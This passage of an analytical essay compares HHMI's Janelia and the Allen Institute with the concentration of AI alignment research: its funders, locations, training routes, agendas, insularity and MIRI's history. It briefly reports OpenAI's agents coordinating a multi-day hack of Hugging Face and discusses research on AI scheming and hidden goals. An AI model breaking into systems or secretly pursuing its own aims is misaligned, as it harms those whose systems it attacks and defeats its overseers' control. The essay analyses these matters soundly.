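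### Could others do the work?

Rubin defended the decision by arguing that Janelia exists to do what universities can't. He told McMurray that both programmes had "first-rate" investigators but were doing work that would happen without Janelia. He said HHMI had a responsibility to use its very large resources for something different, and called the decision "absolutely the right one to make".

This argument is strong for the rodent laboratories, because so many neuroscientists elsewhere study mice. Philippe Mourrain, a Stanford professor who works with *Danionella*, said that the mouse was already overrepresented and that the move made sense. If a few mouse laboratories leave Janelia and carry on at universities, neuroscience loses little and gains a large project on an animal that few people study. The field becomes more varied even though the campus becomes more uniform.

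The argument is harder to reconcile with what HHMI said when it chose the subjects. In 2020 Janelia called itself "uniquely positioned" to make discoveries in 4D cellular physiology. Lippincott-Schwartz told ASCB that its electron microscopes could image whole tissues as well as cells, and that its small groups and project teams suited the problem. Universities could have caught up by 2026, though that would be quick for a field that Janelia expected to need 15 years. Otherwise HHMI was mistaken in 2020 or in 2026, or it raised its standard in between. Even if Rubin is right about the closure, it would follow that the original choice was a poor one.

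Rubin's test also requires somebody to judge how much Janelia still adds to a subject. He and O'Shea had written in 2019 that nobody could recognise in real time when Janelia's involvement stopped being worthwhile, and they introduced fixed terms for that reason. HHMI made the kind of judgement they had thought unreliable when it closed the programmes early. It may have learned something since 2019 that justified an exception. The benefits of whole-brain imaging may also have grown so much that waiting until the 2030s would have done more harm than ending the programmes early.

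Other scientists disagreed about the new subject. Kenneth Miller, a neuroscientist at Columbia University who had not known about *Danionella* before the announcement, thought Janelia seemed to have picked the right animal for studying how a nervous system produces behaviour. He called it "a bold move". Matthew Lovett-Barron, who runs a *Danionella* laboratory at the University of California, San Diego, was excited but surprised. Lovett-Barron and Mourrain stand to gain from Janelia's tools, so Miller's approval is better evidence that the idea appeals beyond the small group already working on the fish.

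Nick Steinmetz of the University of Washington was dismayed that HHMI would put so much money into a "niche topic of uncertain value" when research funding was so poor. His complaint also weakens Rubin's defence, whatever the value of the fish research. Universities may have the skill to continue the work that Janelia is giving up, but they also need the money, and some of that work may stop when grants are scarce.

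Lovett-Barron's surprise suggests that HHMI did not use the open process it had planned in 2019. A public call for proposals would probably have alerted the few laboratories that work on *Danionella*, and some might have entered. Leaders who want to act before others do have reasons to keep quiet, and a board of outside advisers might have rejected such an unfamiliar animal. But HHMI had presented the competitions as a way to make up for its own limited foresight, and more of its scientists than ever now depend on that foresight.

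### Pressure from management and its cost

Rubin and O'Shea would say that somebody has to make such decisions. In 2019 they reported that Janelia drifted towards conventional research unless management pushed against it. Scientists want to continue a successful programme and get the credit for it, and few would vote to close their own field. A campus that let its group leaders choose the subjects would probably still have been studying the original ones in 2040. It would also have had trouble moving 100 people onto one fish species. The project may need that many people because it requires new microscopes, a map of every connection in the fish's brain and software to analyse the recordings, and a single laboratory with only one of these could do little.

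The evidence for the drift is Rubin and O'Shea's own observation. They gave no figures for how Janelia's projects had changed, and leaders who want to change a programme may be quick to see its scientists as conventional. Their observation is still plausible, given the pull of the academic job market.

It supports replacing subjects on a schedule better than it supports replacing them without warning. Under the 2019 plan, a scientist who joined an area in its first year knew roughly when it would end and could time experiments, papers and job applications accordingly. Someone who joined in its tenth year knew they had less time. The pressure against drift would have been just as strong, but people could have prepared for the change.

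Sudden closures may encourage the conventional habits that Janelia's managers want to prevent. Janelia looks for long shots, which may take ten years to show results. Scientists can reasonably take on such a project only if they believe they will have that long. A recruit who thinks the subject could close in four years would be wise to choose experiments that will produce papers in three, and to make sure of being first author. HHMI gained the freedom to move quickly in 2026, but its recruits may become more cautious as a result, or it may have to offer longer guarantees to attract bold ones.

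No one knows yet whether applicants will react this way. Some may find a new, ambitious project more attractive than a guarantee, as Janelia's first recruits evidently did. HHMI also still offers more money and freedom than most employers, and senior scientists with long publication lists have less to fear from a closure. Scientists at the start of their careers, whom Rubin and O'Shea particularly wanted to hire, are the most likely to be put off.

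### What happens when a dominant scientist dies

The taste of powerful scientists can hold back a subject even when they employ nobody outside their own laboratory. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the specialised fields in which 452 eminent life scientists were working when they died prematurely with similar fields whose leading scientists had lived. It developed the earlier research on scientists whose co-authors died suddenly.

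After a star scientist died, the star's collaborators published less in the field, while scientists who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more on average. These newcomers drew on different earlier research, and their papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Few of the stars had been able to block anyone directly by controlling grants or journals. Azoulay and his colleagues concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while that person was alive.

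This is some reason to worry about a campus where the same leaders choose the subjects for decades. If outsiders hesitate to enter a field because of a star who has no authority over them, employees have far more reason to avoid contradicting a director who decides whether their programme continues. It also suggests that a change of leadership can be healthy. Janelia has had several directors, and its subjects changed under them, but Rubin and O'Shea, who explained the 15-year plan in 2019, were both still there to speak for the *Danionella* project in 2026.

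The study is only indirect evidence about campuses, though. The newcomers already had jobs and grants of their own, so they could start publishing in the field once they found it more inviting. Nobody can join Janelia that way. When HHMI closes a programme, its leaders also choose what replaces it and who may work on it, so the field may get a new direction without any independent newcomers. The study does show that fields change after a dominant person goes, and that the new work is often influential. But it didn't measure what the newcomers would have discovered in their old fields, so it doesn't show that science as a whole produces more.

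### A change of course at the Allen Institute

Like Janelia, the donor-backed Allen Institute in Seattle has reorganised its brain research. It changed course in 2020, two years after the death of its founder, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. One of its main programmes, MindScope, studied how the brain's circuits produce vision. GeekWire reported that MindScope would leave the institute's brain science division to become a separate programme, and that a new division for neural computation would open in 2022. The institute's president, Allan Jones, said the changes were in line with Allen's vision. He described its approach as looking for problems suited to large teams and open data sharing.

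To lead the new division, the institute hired Karel Svoboda, a senior group leader at Janelia. He had served on the institute's scientific advisory councils during the previous ten years, so its leaders knew him well, as HHMI's leaders knew the people who planned 4D cellular physiology. According to the Bernstein Network, an association of computational neuroscientists, planning sessions over the following year or so would decide exactly what the division would study. Here too the leadership chose a broad subject and a familiar person, and consulted others about the details.

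The Allen Institute moved more gradually than Janelia, keeping MindScope as a separate programme while it planned the new division. The list of research programmes that accompanies the institute's *Meet the SIPE team* now includes neural dynamics, immunology and the use of AI in biological design, but not MindScope. The institute may have closed it, merged it with another programme or finished it as planned. A donor's institute can reasonably end a fixed-purpose programme when it decides that the programme has done its job.

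Svoboda's move also shows that other employers can protect scientists when a single owner controls their subject. He left one donor-funded institute for another that wanted his kind of neuroscience, years before Janelia changed direction. The rodent researchers who must leave by about 2029 can likewise apply to universities and other institutes worldwide. They would be in a much weaker position if HHMI were the only large employer in their field.

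## How concentrated is AI alignment research already?

An alignment researcher whose main funder loses interest has fewer other places to work than a neuroscientist who must leave Janelia. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical AI safety in 2025, in about 70 organisations. That is twice the 2022 estimate, but Janelia alone had more than 350 scientists in 2019.

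A field can be concentrated in its funding, location, training or ideas, and concentration in one doesn't always mean concentration in the others. For example, a single donor might fund 50 competing research agendas. Most of the available figures cover AI safety, a wider field that includes alignment along with work on security, misuse and policy.

### One large funder and a dozen smaller ones

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Coefficient expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August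 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The effective number of funders measures how far one donor dominates a field. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each funder's share of total funding. Four funders that each give 25% have an effective number of four. If one gives 70% and the other three give 10% each, the effective number falls to 1/(0.49 + 0.03), or about 1.9.

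Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gives estimates for 13 funders, including Manifund itself, a grant-making platform. The shares and effective numbers below are calculated from its figures.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
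| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

In 2025, AI safety philanthropy was about as concentrated as if two donors had each given half the money. Manifund's figure for Coefficient includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million instead raises the effective number of donors for 2025 to 2.0.

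The 2026 figure is less certain because much of the money has not yet appeared in published grants. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. If the foundation gave nothing in 2026, the effective number would be 2.4. The expected amounts also change quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's giving at $350 million in an earlier edition and at $200 million in the November edition.

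Some of the funders are also less separate than they appear in the table. Moskovitz is providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round, and he promised about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, one of the seven smaller funders. Adding those sums to Coefficient's total lowers the effective number only slightly, to 2.9. Shared advice could matter more, because donors who ask the same few people what to support will make some of the same mistakes. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient advises dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which could give billions. The founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which is also on the list, sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme.

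However, several people can make independent decisions with one donor's money. Coefficient has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, and a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used 12 part-time recommenders in 2026. If one of these people turns down an applicant, another may still support them, although colleagues in one organisation share a strategy and a boss.

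Funding is less concentrated by number of grants than by dollars, so people who need small grants have more choice of funder. The bulletin gives 2025 grant counts for five of the funders, and Coefficient made 232 of their 511 grants, or 45%. An organisation that needs $20 million a year has far fewer options. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for one new alignment organisation, Resolution, about as much as all the other listed funders together gave in 2025.

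### What dependence on one funder does

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, proposes testing concentration by asking whether anyone else could take over most of a grantee's budget if its main funder left. He thinks that often no one could, in AI safety and in several other causes that Coefficient supports. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A funder can therefore narrow a field without rejecting anything, because its grantees drop ideas they expect it to dislike.

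Coefficient Giving accepts part of this criticism in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). It concedes that it and Good Ventures account for "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. For example, it was slow to act on the view that advances in AI were making technical safety work more valuable, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already made some grants in that area. It also reports that many of its best grantees want to get only a minority of their money from any single source.

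Lewars acknowledges that he stands to gain if wealthy people spread their money around, because he runs an advisory firm for donors and a fund of his own. He also raises a serious objection to his own view, which is that when several funders can act alone, a harmful project gets money if even one of them mistakes it for a good one. If each funder has a 5% chance of making that mistake, the project's chance of getting money is 5% with one funder, 23% with five independent funders and 49% with 13.

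By the same arithmetic, having more funders makes a good project that looks strange more likely to get funded. If each funder has a 50% chance of seeing such a project's value, a single funder will miss it half the time, but five independent funders will all miss it only 3% of the time. Lewars concludes that a field should have a handful of large, professional funders who share their assessments. Whether that is right for alignment depends on how often well-meant grants do harm. A failed theory of how neural networks work wastes money, but a project that makes AI systems more capable or alienates a government could set back other people's work.

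### Governments and companies

The best-known government programme is the Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The total is less than a tenth of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, and governments supplied only part of it. Other backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

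The project nevertheless adds more variety than its budget suggests. It supports academics in eight countries and invites applications from fields as far apart as computer science and cognitive science. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open, but the institute now considers a similar programme unlikely that year. It still expects to make other academic grants. In the United States, two federal agencies run AI Forge, which funds university-led research on interpretability, control and robustness through one-year awards of about $1.5 million each.

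AI companies probably spend more on alignment than governments do, but their spending has to be inferred from staff numbers. Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) compared investment in safety roles to a rounding error. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* reports that she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. Companies define safety differently, so some of these people may do work that alignment researchers would not count as alignment.

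Those 373 people are a small part of their companies but a large part of the field. If each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the four companies together spend $373 million a year. If Anthropic and DeepMind also employ equal numbers of these people, adding the companies to the 2026 table would raise the effective number of funders from 3.0 to 4.2. Counting only philanthropy therefore makes the funding look more concentrated than it is.

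Company funding brings its own pressures, though. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer, for its article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that policy, communications and legal staff searched research papers for unflattering implications, and that people avoided projects they didn't expect to be able to publish. Even if three of the four companies gave their researchers complete freedom, the field would still lose whatever the fourth suppressed, because outsiders often lack the access needed to repeat the work.

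It is also unclear how much of the companies' published research concerns safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 378 publications by title. Safety's share fell over time at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI. But the analysis counted a short blog post the same as a long paper, and the share at Anthropic could have fallen simply because its product teams had begun to publish more.

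### What Anthropic's staff may give

Anthropic's stock-market debut on 19 November 2026 could change the funding of the whole field. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) puts the combined value of the company's new Public Benefit Fund, the shares that employees have pledged, and the company's matching contributions at about $144 billion, based on the share price of 23 November. The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic's filing describes those promises as revocable, and they are not legally binding.

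This money is for charity in general, and nobody has announced how much will go to AI safety. One percent of the $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, which is more than Coefficient expects to give the field in 2026 but only $144 million a year if spread over ten years. Little of the money will arrive soon. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Money they put into donor-advised funds, which hold charitable donations until the donor chooses recipients, can stay there for years.

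The effect on concentration depends on whose advice the new donors take. Suppose they add $1 billion a year to the 2026 totals. If they give it all through Coefficient, the effective number of funders falls from 3.0 to 2.0. If they set up one independent funder of the same size as Coefficient, it rises to 3.8. Busy employees have good reason to choose Coefficient, whose grantmakers are the most experienced and already know the applicants.

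Independent funders might still share a worldview. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the close ties between Anthropic's people and effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the causes where a donation does the most good and has long supported AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to one of its founders. Critics expect such donors to favour research that makes AI companies look responsible and to avoid groups that want to stop AI development.

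Some recipients would have to refuse the money. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives. The Astralis Foundation takes none from major AI companies or their employees. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts company money. If organisations that assess AI companies keep refusing donations from those companies' employees, they may rely even more on Coefficient while alignment researchers gain new funders.

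### The Bay Area and London

AI safety researchers are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, while Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute are in London. Several newer organisations are making the Bay Area more important. All 15 jobs the OpenAI Foundation was advertising in November 2026 were in San Francisco. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, moved its headquarters there in 2026 and is building a downtown campus for more than 200 people.

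Transformer reports that funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities. In the Bay Area, it would be hard to find a safety researcher without close friends or partners in the same office or at an AI company. These personal ties probably matter more than physical proximity. The Paris laboratories began citing more similar work after they came to share a building, and researchers who also share houses and friends have even more chances to pick up one another's interests.

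Jobs and grants exist elsewhere, but the sums are small by comparison. Astralis supports work in Europe and Asia, including a safety hub in Singapore. In September 2026 the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a Berlin-based fund with no geographic restrictions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's staff work remotely, but it brings them together in the Bay Area for two to four weeks a year.

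The concentration also has a practical cause. Alignment researchers want to study the most advanced AI systems, which a few companies control. Working near those companies may make it easier to hear about unpublished results, move between employers and get access to models. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers think they have to join a company to work on the best models. Transformer also reports that access varies within the companies, and that some employees say they have little more than academics do.

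### How people enter the field

Many newcomers to AI safety take a short course, win a fellowship and then join a nonprofit or a company, whereas biologists usually learn research over years in a university laboratory. The best-known fellowship is MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which pairs people early in their careers with experienced mentors. Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard.

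Coefficient Giving cites MATS's own count that 80% of its former participants later take jobs in AI safety or security, some of them with AI companies or the US government. By that measure the programme is very effective at bringing people into the field, but the figure doesn't show how many would have entered it anyway, and a programme this selective can choose applicants who were already likely to succeed. The programme also gives the people who run it a lot of influence over who becomes an alignment researcher. Their choice of mentors affects which agendas newcomers learn, so the field could become more or less diverse depending on how varied the mentors are.

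Coefficient funds MATS, and according to Transformer, a tight circle of donors linked to effective altruism funds both MATS and ARENA, another training programme. Coefficient also gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, whose courses had trained more than 4,500 people by October 2025. In September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers, with funding from Coefficient. A newcomer can therefore take a BlueDot course, live on a BlueDot grant, attend MATS and join a nonprofit, with Coefficient paying part of the cost at every step.

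A new kind of researcher therefore has little chance of entering the field if the funder doesn't value their work, since the same judgement can count against them several times. A change of priorities at Coefficient would also affect courses, fellowships and jobs at once. At Janelia, by contrast, HHMI employs the scientists but universities train nearly all of them, so HHMI could close the campus without reducing the number of people who earn doctorates in neuroscience.

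Small grants to individuals have also moved from the Long-Term Future Fund to BlueDot. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year but recorded only 20 in 2025. Its parent organisation closed it in August 2026 and replaced it with a new fund. BlueDot had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, almost all of them that year, with an average of about $7,200. Beginners are now much more likely to get a small grant, but many of them apply to the same organisation.

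Universities offer another, growing route into alignment research. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" and that academia has plenty of students. Someone who earns a doctorate in computer science can learn about alignment from a supervisor with no ties to Coefficient. University programmes such as AI Forge are more valuable to the field than one would expect from their modest budgets, because they train people outside the main pipeline.

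### Which ideas get the people

The field's research agendas are more varied than its funders. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) sorts work by agenda and lists which problems each agenda might help to solve. It links 24 agendas to the difficulty of specifying human values, which are complex and depend on context, but only six to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The reviewers write in the accompanying LessWrong post that they spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects.

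A research agenda may be a single organised programme, such as Anthropic's attempt to trace the circuits inside neural networks, or a loose set of habits that hundreds of people follow without a leader. A long list of agendas can make a concentrated field look diverse, as it would if 90% of researchers worked on two agendas and the rest were spread over 50 more. A list can also understate diversity when people use one name for research that has little in common.

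Funding is one sign that some problems get little attention. The Corrigibility Research Fund's first round in 2026 gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Researchers can get money for corrigibility work elsewhere, and many applications may have been poor, but Coefficient's grant to Resolution was more than 1,000 times as large as the whole round.

The field has also become more technical. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists events in its history and assigns each to a research direction. Foundations and strategy, the more philosophical side of the subject, fell from 67% of events in 2005 to 2013 to 6% in 2024 to 2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. Anthropic had more connections than any other organisation or person in the paper's network.

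Theoretical research could have grown in absolute terms even as its share fell sharply, because a handful of people produced most of the early events. The change was also reasonable in many ways, since researchers in 2010 had no powerful language models to experiment on. Older directions often survive under new names. For example, reward modelling, in which a system learns what people want from their judgements, became part of the standard method for training chatbots.

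Mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's internal parts to work out how it computes its answers, is the best test of whether researchers in the field follow fashion. The subject attracted a rush of students and money. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers associated with them. Researchers who had studied language models for years complained that newcomers ignored their work and reinvented existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked that the field's attractions were students who needed advisers, funders who needed people to fund, and free pizza.

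Late in 2025, Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this research. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* uses the term "pragmatic interpretability" for an alternative that keeps many of the tools but gives up the goal of reverse-engineering an entire network. Researchers who take this approach start from a specific danger, such as a model with hidden goals, and use simple methods to detect it or change the model's behaviour. They then test the methods on a related task they can measure.

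DeepMind's retreat counts against the strongest version of the claim that the field is a monoculture, because people at a leading company publicly changed their minds about a popular idea. Other organisations were also free to disagree. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences invited proposals on interpretability, and AI Forge was funding work on it in universities. If one owner had employed most interpretability researchers, the same decision could have ended the original programme everywhere.

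Researchers may have crowded into a subject for several years because prominent people liked it, and might then leave together for the same reason, so their leaving doesn't show that the field had divided its people sensibly beforehand. The subject's popularity doesn't prove a mistake either, since many of them could have chosen it independently and for good reasons.

### Charges of insularity

Transformer's article on insularity makes the broadest case against the field. It says AI safety researchers have built a separate system in which young people can train, find funding and publish without dealing with anyone outside. Many post their results on LessWrong, a forum popular with people interested in rationality, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Even people who work on alignment professionally must win the trust of existing Alignment Forum members before they can join.

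Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they didn't publish at mainstream conferences. They typically said that they were already working with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people who believe it have no reason to look for critics they haven't met. Transformer discloses in its article that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the organisation at the centre of the story. The magazine therefore has an interest in staying on good terms with Coefficient Giving, but it published the criticism anyway.

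In a 2025 paper that Transformer quotes, Christopher Summerfield and co-authors apply the criticism to research on scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its developers didn't intend. They compare it with attempts to teach language to apes about 50 years ago, when researchers who hoped to find language read too much into what the animals did. They write that most papers reporting scheming come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community that already expected very powerful AI soon. Such authors may be quick to interpret ambiguous behaviour as scheming. Summerfield and his co-authors take the risk of scheming seriously and want stricter experiments.

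Events since then have made it harder to blame reports of dangerous behaviour on worried researchers alone. In its account of its 2026 grants, Coefficient mentions that OpenAI's agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, over several days. This happened outside the kind of artificial test that the 2025 paper criticised, but it is still unclear why the agents did it. An agent that breaks into a system because it is recklessly pursuing its assigned task needs a different remedy from one that is hiding a goal of its own, and researchers who expect scheming may confuse the two.

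Another 2025 paper, by Roytburg and Miller, examines the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, which is more concerned with harms such as discrimination and surveillance. They found that a few authors provide most of the links between the two fields. If those authors moved to other subjects, the two fields could lose much of their contact with each other even if both kept all their money and staff.

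### The case that the field is broader than it looks

How narrow the field looks depends partly on whom the critics count. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that AI safety is much broader than research on existential risk, because many computer scientists work on practical problems such as making systems robust and reliable. Few of them post on LessWrong or need money from Coefficient. Their work offers some protection if the core community is mistaken, but less if the mistake is about how to control systems more capable than people, because much of the work concerns the faults of present systems.

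People who work on advanced AI also came to it by different routes. Many credit the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago. Stuart Russell was already an established computer scientist when he founded an alignment centre at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. Others came from mainstream machine learning and rejected much of the early theory. They share a worry about powerful AI, but they don't necessarily agree on why it is dangerous or how to reduce the danger.

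Close ties also save time, which matters a lot to people who think transformative AI could arrive within a few years. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and that three months in AI is like three years elsewhere. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a small team, said taking on someone he already knew was far easier than vetting a stranger.

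Hobbhahn's argument is stronger than Altair's. Researchers can avoid slow journals and still get criticism by posting a paper online and sending it to a hostile expert the same day. But hiring acquaintances saves time by excluding strangers, who are the people most likely to bring different ideas.

Funders can move fast with outsiders too. In 2026 Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician and Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute encouraging leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. It decided 12 days after first talking with him. A Fields Medal makes a stranger unusually easy to vet, so a talented graduate student with an odd idea would have had a harder time.

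## How have alignment institutes fared inside and outside universities?

Most of the evidence about standalone campuses comes from biology, but two institutes that worked on AI alignment are old enough to have a track record. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, has been independent of any university since it began in 2000. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was part of the University of Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. Both tried to protect their researchers from academic pressures, much as Janelia does. MIRI's leaders chose to give up their main research programme, whereas FHI lost its place at Oxford.

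### MIRI stops publishing

From 2013 MIRI worked mainly on agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal reasoner should think and act when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. In 2017 it added a second programme to seek a new foundation for AI that people could understand from the start. Its researchers believed that the usual way of training neural networks, making many small adjustments that improve performance, would produce systems too opaque to align.

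In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained why in MIRI's *2018 Update*. He thought a successful theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and that nobody could predict which ideas would do so. Researchers who expected to publish had begun to avoid thoughts that might turn out to be dangerous. People at closed MIRI retreats, where everyone agreed to share nothing, reported that they could think more freely.

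Soares also made an argument similar to Rubin's case for distance. He wrote that early work in a science has often come from solitary or geographically isolated people, perhaps because they don't have to keep translating a new idea into the language everyone else uses. But MIRI's main programme was far more isolated than anything at Janelia, even though MIRI had an office in a university city. Janelia's scientists publish their results and send their tools to hundreds of laboratories.

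Soares wrote that MIRI expected this to make recruits harder to attract and assess, reduce feedback from outside researchers, and make it harder for donors to tell whether the work deserved support. He thought faster research would make up for these drawbacks.

The policy also made MIRI's hiring riskier. MIRI had once required new researchers to match its taste in problems extremely closely, and in 2018 it still wanted people who were "fairly close". Soares told readers who weren't excited by MIRI's earlier theories that they probably wouldn't like the new work either. The people most likely to find a flaw were therefore unlikely to be hired, and the policy kept them from reading the results from outside.

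### A programme that "largely failed"

In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares reported that the 2017 programme had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, was hopeful enough about it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work.

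The leaders' decision is hard to explain as groupthink. They had staked their reputations on an unusual idea and surrounded themselves with people who liked it, yet they publicly dropped it after less than four years. They may have dropped it too soon. Rubin would have allowed ten years, but Soares believed that alignment researchers faced a deadline and that progress was too slow to meet it.

MIRI's secrecy did its damage after the programme failed, by making the failure hard to learn from. When a biology project fails, other laboratories can usually read the papers and work out what went wrong. Outsiders have no such record of MIRI's programme, so they can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right. They might repeat MIRI's mistakes, or avoid a sound theory because MIRI pursued it badly.

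MIRI did publish some of its other research. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant introduced a mathematical description of agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses considered. Evan Hubinger compared 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI, a comparison that researchers elsewhere could use directly. MIRI warned that its public output was unrepresentative, but it clearly supported more than one research agenda.

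People still disagree about what this achieved. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee giving a personal opinion called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people in AI discuss agency. Critics say the theory has little connection to the neural networks that companies build. Some also think MIRI showed poor judgement by planning for years to have a small team create a self-improving AI. Defenders reply that the plan's first step was to understand the problem, so MIRI had built nothing dangerous when it got stuck there.

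MIRI may have made the field more varied by exploring ideas that hardly anyone else was pursuing, and its isolation may also have made those ideas harder to correct. After their own approach to alignment failed, its leaders were still pessimistic about most others. But they also considered having MIRI host several competing approaches, because they were less sure which one was best.

### The campus MIRI didn't build

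When the pandemic closed the Berkeley office in 2020, many of MIRI's researchers moved into shared houses in fairly rural areas. MIRI reported surprisingly large benefits. Research felt faster, and people changed direction more readily, most significantly when they decided to move away from the 2017 programme. If the researchers were right about the cause, seclusion helped them abandon a failing idea. But they were judging their own productivity, in a year when MIRI was disappointed by its concrete results, and MIRI acknowledged that a retreat probably gets much of its energy from being new and short.

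MIRI then looked for a permanent version. *MIRI location optimization (and related topics) discussion*, a 2021 post, describes a search for a quiet campus close to nature, with at least 20 acres and preferably more than 50. After hundreds of hours of research, MIRI favoured sites near Bellingham, a town of 90,000 people in Washington State, and Peekskill, a small town about 70 minutes by train from New York City. Very few properties offered the seclusion MIRI wanted along with access to restaurants, an airport, jobs for partners and new people to meet.

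A commenter from Open Philanthropy, speaking personally, warned that either place would make it hard to hire good people, especially those with working partners. Others liked the idea. One reader thought Bellingham's semi-isolation would be excellent for concentration, but that a "research institute in the woods" suited one particular strategy and would leave MIRI less able to change course.

MIRI stayed in the Bay Area. It had come to think Bellingham was too isolated, and it worried about Lyme disease around Peekskill. But its main reason was that it no longer knew what kind of organisation it would be in two or five years, and it didn't want to pay for a move based on a guess. This was wise, because by 2023 MIRI had begun to concentrate on persuading governments and the public, and a forest campus would have been a poor base for that work. Building a campus makes a donor's bet on an agenda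 harder to reverse. HHMI could switch Janelia's research from mice to fish, but turning the campus into a policy institute would have been much harder.

### From research to policy

MIRI (2024) says it began to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021 and turned towards public awareness and governance in 2023. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public reaction to ChatGPT had made them more hopeful about regulation. At least one researcher disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best, and MIRI published her objection with the announcement. MIRI (2025) says its governance work mainly aims to find out how to halt the development of superintelligence. It has also returned to academic meetings, with six papers from its governance team accepted for a workshop at a leading machine learning conference, according to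 MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026).

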